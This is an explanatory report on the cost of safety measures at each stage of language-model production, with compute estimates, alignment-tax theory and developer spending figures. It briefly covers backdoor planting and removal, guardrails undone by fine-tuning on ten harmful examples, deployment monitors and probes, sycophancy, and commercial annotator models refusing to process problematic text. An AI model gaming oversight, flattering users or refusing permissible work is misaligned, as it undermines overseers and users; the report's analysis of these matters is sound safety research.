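# Where in AI model production safety measures are cheap

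## How a model is produced and what a safety measure can cost

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. To produce a model, developers collect text, train a network on it, train the network further on narrower material, often make smaller or more compact copies, test the result and then run it for users. A safety measure is anything a developer does during this process to make the model less likely to cause harm, such as removing instructions for weapons from the training text or training the model to refuse certain requests. Compared with producing the same model without the measure, this takes more computing power, labour or time, or makes the model less capable. Researchers call this difference the safety tax or alignment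 tax.

How much a safety measure costs depends a good deal on the stage of production where the developer adds it. A measure that reuses work the developer has already paid for at that stage can be much cheaper than the same measure run on its own.

### From crawled text to a base model

Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its production is convenient to follow because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. Commercial models are larger, but their makers rarely publish the intermediate steps.

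Most of the corpus began as a crawl of the web. Simple rules and a language detector cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Two small classifiers then labeled every remaining document. One assigned it to one of 24 topics and the other scored its quality. The team used these labels to decide how often a document would appear in training. In one example, it dropped the worst 40% of a topic and repeated the best 5% seven times. Adding academic papers, code and mathematics produced a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. At this stage the developer pays for repeated passes over a huge body of text, staff who design the filters, and small trial models that help choose the proportions.

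Pretraining turns that mix into a base model. The network predicts each next token, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. Pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens. Nearly all the expense is chip time, and pretraining plus the two short stages after it took about 47 of the project's 56 days.

Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, selected dataset. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, question-answering, instructions and worked reasoning, much of it generated by other models. A further stage trained the model on long documents so that it could handle more text at once. These runs are short compared with pretraining, so making, choosing and testing the data accounts for a larger share of the cost.

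### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant by shaping how it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training commonly happens during fine-tuning, in runs that also serve other purposes. For example, according to NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of the larger model covered safety together with reasoning, chat and tool use. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove a chosen ability or body of knowledge from a finished model, uses much the same methods.

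In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and is then trained on them, and writing the answers tends to be most of the work. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a run in which answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the elapsed time.

This stage can also damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model that the Indian company Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages. The rewards covered mathematics, science and instruction following, but not the language of the answer. Scores on those tasks rose, but on questions that called for extracting an answer from an Indian-language text, the share of answers in English went from 8.7% to 91.7%. A habit of refusing dangerous requests could plausibly erode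 in the same way if later rewards don't cover it, so an early safety measure may need to be checked again after every later stage.

### Smaller and more compact copies

Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a teacher's outputs. At each step, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for many candidate tokens, which give it more information than the single next token used in ordinary pretraining. NVIDIA's Lightning model, with 30 billion parameters, was trained on 1 trillion tokens to match the teacher's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position. The developer pays to run the teacher over the same text as well as to train the student. Distillation can happen at different stages. NVIDIA used it to train both of its models before the later rounds of training, then used it again on the larger one near the end to combine the skills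 of several specialist teachers.

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. It can take very little compute. For the 8-bit version in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran just 256 samples of fine-tuning data through the model to calibrate the rounding. The 4-bit version of that model's successor served 2.43 times as much text as the 16-bit original on the same kind of workload. Heavier compression takes more compute. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model for local use, compressed to roughly two bits per number, that needed 26 billion tokens of distillation from its full-precision version to recover part of the lost accuracy. Quantization of that kind is a training run, so it could serve other training goals too.

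### Testing, deployment and the branches between

Before release, the developer tests candidate versions of the model on a set of questions and uses the scores to choose among them. Testing takes compute to generate the answers and staff time to judge them. Ettinger and colleagues note that testing took a larger share of compute during fine-tuning than before it, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers.

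In deployment, the developer pays for computation on every token for as long as the model stays in service. Safety measures here include a second model that reads conversations, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token). Such monitors have a per-use cost, which recurs with every token served, while filtering a corpus has a one-off cost per model.

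In practice, model production branches and returns to earlier stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that each Olmo 3 base model went through a shared round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples before splitting into a "Think" variant and an "Instruct" variant. After the first release, the team gave the larger Think model another 21 days of reinforcement learning, which produced Olmo 3.1. NVIDIA released base, fine-tuned and 4-bit versions of each of its two models. Gnani.AI started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano base, from which Lightning also descends, then ran its own continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An 8-bit version is planned.

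When a model branches into several versions, applying a safety measure before the split can save repeated work. Any filtering NVIDIA did on the Nano corpus applied to both lines of descent, whereas a measure applied to one finished version covers only that version. But earlier measures have to survive more processing, and only new tests on each descendant can show whether they did.

### Counting the compute

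Compute is usually compared in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate the number of FLOPs in most cases. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the reasoning behind them.

To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Serving therefore costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. The backward pass computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the activations, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOPs, for a total of 6:

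$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{serve}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For the larger Olmo 3, pretraining takes 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ FLOPs, and serving takes 64 billion FLOPs per token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so for them *N* counts only the active ones. Lightning has 3 billion active parameters and its teacher has 12 billion. For each token of distillation, the teacher's forward pass takes 2 × 12 = 24 billion FLOPs, which is more than the 6 × 3 = 18 billion needed to train Lightning.

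The rules leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at typically under 10% of compute for the models it covers, but *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) adds a term for it that grows with the length of the text, so long documents take more compute than the rules predict. FLOPs are also a poor guide to machine time. The rules imply that training on an answer takes three times as much work as writing it, yet Morrison and colleagues found that in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the writing took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step. A quantized model performs roughly as many operations as the original, but each is less demanding, which a FLOP count does not register.

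### Three kinds of safety tax

Compute is only part of the alignment tax. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses because of a safety measure. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, early versions did worse on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. Refusals of harmless requests also count as a performance tax. Leike suggests measuring such losses by the extra compute needed when serving the model to restore its old performance. If the safer model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike also gives a tax of 40% for a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the extra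 answers, as in the first example, makes it 30%. The tax can be negative, as when people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model.

The development tax is what the developer spends before release on labellers, researchers, software and compute. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of that work did not depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller fraction of the cost of a bigger project.

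The time-to-deployment tax is the delay a safety measure adds before a model is released. OpenAI's fine-tuning pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 and later took about three months, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike doubted that the saving would last, because he expected more capable models to need different techniques at some point.

Leike's categories have no obvious place for the expense of running a safety measure after release. A monitor that reads every conversation, for example, may leave the model's ability intact and add little expense before release, yet still raise the cost of each token. The earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date, and counts the cost of operating a system as well as the cost of building it. This report uses the separate term per-use cost for the operating expense. A percentage also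 means little without its base, because 1% of training compute, 1% of serving compute and one benchmark point are different quantities.

### Sharing a cost already paid

The marginal cost of a safety measure is what it adds to the cost of a stage that the developer would run anyway. A piggybacking measure keeps this low by reusing a training run, data pass or computation that the developer already needs. For example, when a developer runs a model over every document in a corpus to score its quality, the model can also score each document for dangerous content in the same pass.

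*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that label a document on 18 properties in one pass, including educational value, writing quality, harmful content and personal data. On a single H100 chip, the largest model reads about 50,000 tokens a second and writes about 3,900, or roughly 1,900 read and 140 written per document. Another label would add about eight tokens of output and perhaps forty of instructions, increasing the total tokens per document by under 3%. Adding the label in a separate pass would require reading the whole document again.

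The human work is a bigger burden than the machine time, however. The existing label covers inappropriate or harmful content in general, so a developer worried about, say, virology would have to define a new category and gather examples of it. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks on their written guidelines. They also had to label some documents by hand because the commercial models they used as annotators sometimes refused to process problematic text. Such refusals would be more common with a label for dangerous material than with most other labels.

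Other teams have shared the work differently. For a Hindi model, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that one large model scored the same 320,000 sampled documents for educational usefulness and toxicity, and that small classifiers trained on those scores then scored the full corpus. The French-English project *Gaperon* (2025) planned a classifier that would produce a quality label and a subject label in a single pass, but in the end trained it only on quality. The Olmo team ran two separate models over its academic papers solely to remove personal data, so that measure shared no computation with other steps.

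Judging a safety measure at any stage therefore requires knowing what the developer has already paid for, how much the measure adds to that cost, and how much safety the extra spending buys. The table gives one candidate for sharing at each stage.

| Stage | What the developer already pays for | A measure that could share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus filtering | Reading and scoring every document | A danger score from the same reading |
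| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of training | Safer documents in place of dangerous ones |
| Mid-training | Making and choosing special data | Safety material in the same mix |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers, rewards, generation | Refusal examples and safety rewards in the same runs |
| Distillation | Running the teacher, training the student | A teacher that is already safer |
| Quantization | Calibration, sometimes retraining | Harmful requests among the calibration samples |
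| Pre-release testing | Generating and judging answers | Harmful requests in the same test run |
| Deployment | Computing activations for every token | A probe that reads those activations |

The benefit of a safety measure is harder to quantify than its cost. A low attack success rate at release can mean that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or only that it refuses to share it. The difference matters once someone else can train the model further, so researchers also measure tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to restore what a safety measure removed.

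## When a safety measure is cheap in theory

Over the lifetime of a model, a safety measure can cost the developer money in four ways:

$$\text{total added cost} = F + uT + L + W$$

*F* is the one-off cost, *u* is the cost per token, and *T* is the number of tokens the model serves before the developer retires it. *L* is the value of any ability the model loses, and *W* is the cost of releasing the model later. Leike's development, performance and time-to-deployment taxes correspond to *F*, *L* and *W*.

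Adding the terms together requires a common unit, which in practice is money. Compute is easy to convert, but *L* and *W* are harder to price because they depend on what customers would have paid and on what rivals do in the meantime. A month's delay, for example, is expensive when a competitor is about to release something similar. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* presents an economic model of competing developers in which safety tends to be higher when one developer can produce performance much more cheaply than the others, and lower when they are evenly matched.

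### Which costs shrink with scale

Heavier use spreads *F* over more tokens, so doubling *T* halves the one-off cost per token. It doesn't reduce the per-use cost. A monitor that adds 1% to the cost of serving a thousand users also adds 1% to the cost of serving a billion. Heavier use usually doesn't reduce the loss of ability either, since every user gets the same weaker answers.

The relative cost of a safety measure also depends on model size. Human work takes a smaller share of the budget as models grow, as Leike expected based on InstructGPT. The relative cost of a separate monitor of fixed size also falls, although a small monitor may miss more of what a stronger model is doing. A measure that takes a fixed percentage of training compute does not become relatively cheaper.

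For safety training, the answer depends on how much more of it a larger model needs. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, treats the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as a power of model size:

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

If the developer's whole budget grows in proportion to *N*, safety's share of it changes as $N^{\alpha-1}$, so it falls when α is below 1 and rises when α is above 1. Canale estimated α for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that fooled it. The estimate used public data on Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same text, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to *N*. The compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. At that rate, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much safety compute, and safety's share of the total falls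 by 60%.

In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent varied by problem. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). The exponent was 0.48 for risky stated dispositions and 0.89 for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they say, but the sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to tell whether the share was falling. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger was enough to remove the backdoor, while general safety training without the trigger failed at four of the five model sizes tested.

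These exponents probably shouldn't be extended to much larger models. The pilot used a light form of fine-tuning and two-choice questions, and even for the problems with low exponents, the slope rose toward 1 among the largest models. Canale proves that when the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a curve fitted to small models underestimates the effort that large ones need. For example, suppose safety work on a small model consists of 90 units that grow as $N^{0.5}$ and 10 units that grow as $N^{1.2}$. In a model 100 times larger, the 90 units become 900 and the 10 become about 2,500, so the fast-growing part rises from a tenth of the work to nearly three-quarters.

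### A one-off measure against a monitor

Consider a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens. One safety measure adds 1% to training compute, paid once. Another is a monitor that adds 1% to the compute for every token served. By the rules of thumb from the previous section, the two cost the same when

$$0.01 \times 6ND = 0.01 \times 2N \times T \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 3D$$

The size of the model cancels out. With *D* at 15 trillion, the monitor has used as much compute as the one-off measure after 45 trillion tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is 9 × 10²² FLOPs each. More generally, a measure that uses a fraction *g* of serving compute takes 3*D* × *f*/*g* tokens to match one that uses a fraction *f* of training compute.

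A popular model can pass 45 trillion tokens quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 46 trillion a day across its models. Gemini 4 Neon launched on November 18 and had processed 100 trillion API tokens by December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). At that average pace, Neon takes about a week to process 45 trillion tokens. A research model that serves a few billion tokens may never get near the break-even point, and the monitor is cheaper for its developer.

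The result depends heavily on the two percentages. If the monitor uses 0.01% of serving compute, break-even moves to 4.5 quadrillion tokens. Neon would take about two years to reach that at the same pace, and Google would quite possibly have replaced it by then. So even for a heavily used model, a light enough monitor can use less compute than a modest addition to pretraining.

The example counts arithmetic and ignores how efficiently chips perform it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that training typically runs at 40–60% of a chip's peak speed, while writing answers can run at as little as 1%, because the model produces tokens one after another and the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. In one of the paper's scenarios, training and reading prompts both run at 50% and writing at 1%, with an average request of 70 tokens read and 215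 written. On average, a serving FLOP then takes about 38 times as much chip time as a training FLOP. If the monitor adds 1% to serving time, it uses more chip time than the one-off measure after 1.2 trillion tokens, instead of the original 45 trillion. But a monitor that reads a finished conversation can process it in one pass, like a prompt, so its FLOPs take about as much chip time as training FLOPs and the 45 trillion estimate is closer to correct. Large services also handle many requests together, which raises efficiency above 1%, and quantization reduces the chip time each serving operation takes.

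Long conversations also make a monitor reach break-even sooner. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds the compute for attention over both prompt and output to that of the forward pass, so a monitor that uses 1% of the total uses more compute. The example also leaves out staff time, lost ability and delay, and it assumes that the developer applies the one-off measure only once, although a developer who trains a new base model every year would have to repeat it each time.

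If a safety measure slightly lowers a model's quality, the developer can restore it by training longer, which adds compute once, or by using a larger model, which adds compute for every token. For a heavily used model, longer training will often take less compute overall. Sardana and colleagues show that a small model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less. They calculate that if a model is expected to serve 10 trillion tokens at the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data cuts total compute by 28%.

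### When a measure can share a stage

For a piggybacking measure to keep *F* small, four conditions have to hold.

1. The developer would run the stage anyway. A company that builds on someone else's base model has no pretraining run to share, and a team that filters its corpus with simple rules has no classifier pass to which it could add a danger score.
2. The measure fits into the existing run and doesn't need a second one. For its V3 model, DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU hours of pretraining and 0.1 million for all the training after it. Repeating the later stages would add under 4% to the total, whereas repeating pretraining would nearly double it.
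3. The developer can correct the measure's mistakes later. If a filter removes harmless biology along with dangerous virology, mid-training is a chance to put the harmless part back. A dangerous document that slipped through is harder to deal with, since the developer then has to rely on unlearning.
4. Later stages don't undo the measure. Safety habits can be as fragile as the language habit that Gnani.AI's model lost: Canale cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

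The second and third conditions matter most in pretraining. Suppose a measure adds 1% to the cost of pretraining but has a one-in-twenty chance of forcing the developer to restart the run. Its expected cost is about 6% of the pretraining cost, before counting the delay. If compute is divided between pretraining and later stages as it was at DeepSeek, the same chance of having to repeat everything after pretraining adds only about 0.2% to total training compute. Failed experiments are therefore much less expensive in fine-tuning than in pretraining, which is a reason to try pretraining measures on small models first.

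The third and fourth conditions also tend to conflict. If a little fine-tuning can correct a measure, a little may also remove it, either by accident in a later stage or on purpose after release. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, discusses one possible cause, the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some kinds of fine-tuning alter a model's refusals more easily than its knowledge. According to the survey, the hypothesis has support only in selected models and settings. Where the hypothesis holds, the stage where an error is easiest to fix is also a poor place to add a measure that has to resist tampering.

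### A geometric theory of lost ability

Compute estimates give no idea of *L*. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive it from the way a model represents information. At any one layer, the activations are a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width, and the list can be pictured as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Safety is a direction *v*, and moving the activations along it makes the model safer. Each ability also has a direction, the one in which a small movement improves performance fastest. All the ability directions together span a subspace *C*. The alignment tax rate is

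$$\tau = \lVert P_C v \rVert^2$$

where *v* has length 1 and $P_C v$ is its projection onto *C*, roughly the shadow that the safety direction casts on the abilities. A rate of 0 means that safety is perpendicular to every ability, and a rate of 1 means that it lies entirely among them.

Training can move the activations only so far before the model becomes too different from the original, and fine-tuning methods often include a penalty to prevent this. Young calls the permitted distance *B*. For a single ability at angle α to safety, the greatest safety gain $\Delta_S$ available with a change $\Delta_C$ in ability is

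$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

This curve is the main result. If the developer keeps all abilities exactly as they were, the largest possible safety gain is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, where *B* is the gain available without that restriction. For example, when the safety and ability directions are 120° apart, the tax rate $\tau$ is 0.25. The developer can then get 87% of *B* without lowering ability, but getting the remaining 13% lowers ability by 0.5*B*.

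The tax rate τ is 1 both when safety and ability rise together and when a safety gain requires an equal loss of ability, because its definition squares the projection. The first case occurs at an angle of 0°, where the formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, and the second at 180°. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of ability, but the formula doesn't support this. It is safer to read τ as a measure of how strongly safety and ability are linked, and to check the sign separately before concluding that safety gains reduce ability.

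The theory also predicts that part of the tax can shrink as models get wider. Some abilities overlap with safety only because the model has to pack many unrelated concepts into a limited number of dimensions, *d*. If *m* such abilities point in random directions, they add about *m*/*d* to the tax rate. Forty-one of them would add one percentage point in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and half a point in one twice as wide. This benefit disappears if the number of abilities grows as fast as the width. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves, and widening the model doesn't remove them. Young's example is persuasive writing, which relies on the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and emotions as manipulation.

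A developer could test this by measuring the rate for each ability across a family of models to see which rates fall. The results in *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) don't reliably show such a fall. *Lying Is Just a Phase* divided benchmark scores by model width, and in all five model families tested, a negative correlation between scores became strongly positive. In Pythia, it went from −0.99 to +0.96. This method can produce a positive correlation even if the tax hasn't changed, because benchmark scores have an upper limit, so dividing two of them by the same growing number makes both fall with size.

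Young's paper contains no new experiments. It fits earlier findings into the theory after the fact, and Young acknowledges that other models of the trade-off would fit them too. The results depend on concepts being linear directions and on training making small changes. They describe average behaviour, and the tax for resisting deliberate attacks is probably higher. The theory also takes the safety direction as given, so it could assign a low tax to a change that makes a model sound cautious without making it safer. It doesn't cover compute, staff time or delay. The theory may eventually help a developer predict *L* before paying for a training run, but for now it is sensible to follow *EvalSafetyGap*'s recommendation to measure safety and usefulness together and not assume a loss.

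### Risk reduced per unit of cost

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a simple economic account of how a developer chooses among safety measures once it has estimated how much usefulness each would sacrifice. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. In the model, a developer is willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it uses this safety budget on the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. The developer gets more safety if its techniques improve or if someone persuades it to enlarge the budget. One of the units Redwood suggests for measuring the loss is slowdown. For example, a measure might be as burdensome as making all of the developer's work, human and computational, 20% slower.

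The rule works well in two situations. In one, the developer cares about the same risks as the person giving the advice but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less but will make concessions up to a fixed overall limit, for instance to keep valuable employees from leaving, and lets those employees choose the concessions. In both situations, someone who wants to reduce the risk decides how to spend a known budget.

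A company that adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff has a reason to pick whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may do little about the risk. Outside assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their own audience. Laws name measures in advance and favour those that outsiders can verify. Redwood Research thinks such cases may matter more than the simple ones, and recommends judging each proposal by its political feasibility as well as its benefit. Feasibility depends partly on the cost to the developer and partly on how easy the request is to explain and check, so a cheap change to a training mix could lose out to an expensive audit that is easier to explain and check.

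Ranking safety measures by the ratio of risk removed to slowdown can also fail. Suppose a developer will accept a 5% slowdown. One measure causes a 0.5% slowdown and removes 5% of the risk, and another causes a 5% slowdown and removes 30%. The first has the better ratio, 10 against 6, but adopting it leaves room for only a further 4.5%, which is too little for the second. The developer then removes 5% of the risk when it could have removed 30%. The ranking can also mislead when measures overlap. Two filters that catch the same documents may each have an excellent ratio, but the second adds almost nothing once the first is in place.

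Some measures may need no safety budget. Advocates of "alignment windfalls" argue that certain safety work also increases a company's profits within months, so companies will adopt it without being pushed. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. It had real upfront costs, but it turned base models into products that people wanted to use. In the cost formula, *L* is negative and outweighs the other terms. The small InstructGPT that people preferred to GPT-3 also needs under 1% as much compute per token. In one study covered by Canale's review, the same kind of training made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved models with 13 and 52 billion.

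The argument is convincing for problems that customers notice, such as rude or unreliable answers, but weaker for rare and severe ones. Hardly any customer will ask for help with a biological weapon, so a model that can't provide it is worth little more to most buyers. Companies would also probably adopt a profitable measure anyway, so safety advocates add less by promoting it. They can still make a difference by finding profitable measures that companies have overlooked.

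The main objection to looking for cheap measures is that a low cost doesn't imply a useful benefit. Adding a sentence to a model's instructions asking it to be careful costs almost nothing and may achieve almost nothing. The usual reply is that what matters is the ratio of benefit to cost, which is zero for a useless measure however little it costs. This is right, but the ratio depends on how the developer measures benefit. Refusal training may have a high ratio if the benefit is a lower attack success rate on the released model, but a low one if the benefit is tamper resistance and ten examples are enough to undo the training.

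## What developers' accounts show about where compute goes

Converting a percentage of training or serving compute into money requires knowing the total spent on each. Company accounts give total spending but rarely break it down by stage. Some of that breakdown appears in technical reports on single models, which divide chip time by stage but leave out most of the company's spending.

### What a large developer spends

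On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its first public share sale, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The 2026 figure was 55% of revenue. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

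Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year over a similar period. Anthropic's compute bill was 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, as Dina reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

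About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute and infrastructure bill, $5 billion of $9.9 billion, went on short-term commitments, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news item on the filing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. One percent of the quarter's bill is $99 million, but a safety measure that adds 1% to compute would add more than that if the company is short of chips and has to buy the extra compute at the short-term price.

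By contrast, a company with chips to spare can run safety tests on them at almost no extra cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the filing and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. If demand falls short of that capacity, Anthropic will have idle chips for safety tests. So the same measure could be expensive for Anthropic in one year and close to free a few years later.

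### Serving, research and final training runs

A developer's total compute spending doesn't show how much went to serving customers and how much to building models, but revenue sometimes sets an upper limit on the amount spent on serving. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $376 million and spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of it, or about $944 million in total, according to figures in Parekh (2026), *AI*. Unless Anthropic was serving its users at a loss, serving took at most $376 million of this, and at least 60% went to research and training.

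By the second quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to 48 cents per dollar. The argument no longer works at that level, because serving could have accounted for the whole $5.6 billion and still left a profit. A shift toward serving could explain the fall, but so could cheaper serving or more revenue per token.

In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving models. Final training runs of released models took only a minority of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, basic research and unreleased models.

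OpenAI's business has grown a lot since then, so the split has probably changed. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. These payments are a poor measure of compute because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, also receives a share of its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving together.

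Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as debatable whether that capacity belongs in the developer's compute total. This matters for monitors because the cost of running one on a partner's cloud might not appear in the developer's compute bill.

### Stage by stage

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the best-known compute breakdown for a single model. DeepSeek pretrained V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute's figures for its open model, Olmo 3, allow a coarser comparison, measured in days on a cluster of 1,024 chips.

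| Model | Stage | Chip time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining | 2,664,000 GPU hours | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Extension to longer texts | 119,000 GPU hours | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 GPU hours | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | Pretraining, mid-training and long texts | 47 days | 84% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | Fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning | 9 days | 16% |

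Everything after pretraining took 124,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek rounds to 0.1 million, or 4.4% of the total. Nearly all of that went to extending the model to longer texts. Fine-tuning took less than 0.2% of the total, so repeating it ten times would have taken under 2%.

Olmo's share for fine-tuning is about ninety times larger. Part of the gap comes from counting in days, which overstates any run that used only some of the cluster. Olmo 3 Think is also a reasoning model, and training a model to write out long chains of working before it answers takes far more reinforcement learning.

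Few developers publish compute hours for mid-training, distillation or quantization. The rules of thumb for counting FLOPs give rough figures for the models already mentioned.

| Stage | Example | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Olmo 3 32B, 5.5 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Mid-training | Olmo 3 32B, 100 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²² |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Olmo 3 32B, per billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
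| Reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 32B, per billion tokens written and trained on | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Distillation | NVIDIA's Lightning, 1 trillion tokens, teacher included | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Quantization with retraining | NVIDIA's Bolt, 26 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Quantization with calibration only | Nemotron 3 Super, 256 samples of an assumed 10,000 tokens | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Serving | Olmo 3 32B, per trillion tokens | 6.4 × 10²² |

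The models differ in size, so only the Olmo rows are directly comparable. Olmo's mid-training used 1.8% as much compute as its pretraining. Serving overtakes pretraining in total compute after about 16.5 trillion tokens, three times the number in the pretraining run.

The amount of compute used varies enormously across stages. Doubling the compute for calibrating a quantized model would add a negligible amount, while adding 1% to pretraining would use about as much compute as half the mid-training run. A large percentage increase in a small stage can therefore look alarming even when it adds little compute. A small stage also has little computation for a safety measure to reuse, so a measure that needs many tokens will have to process most of them separately.

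### The growth of reinforcement learning

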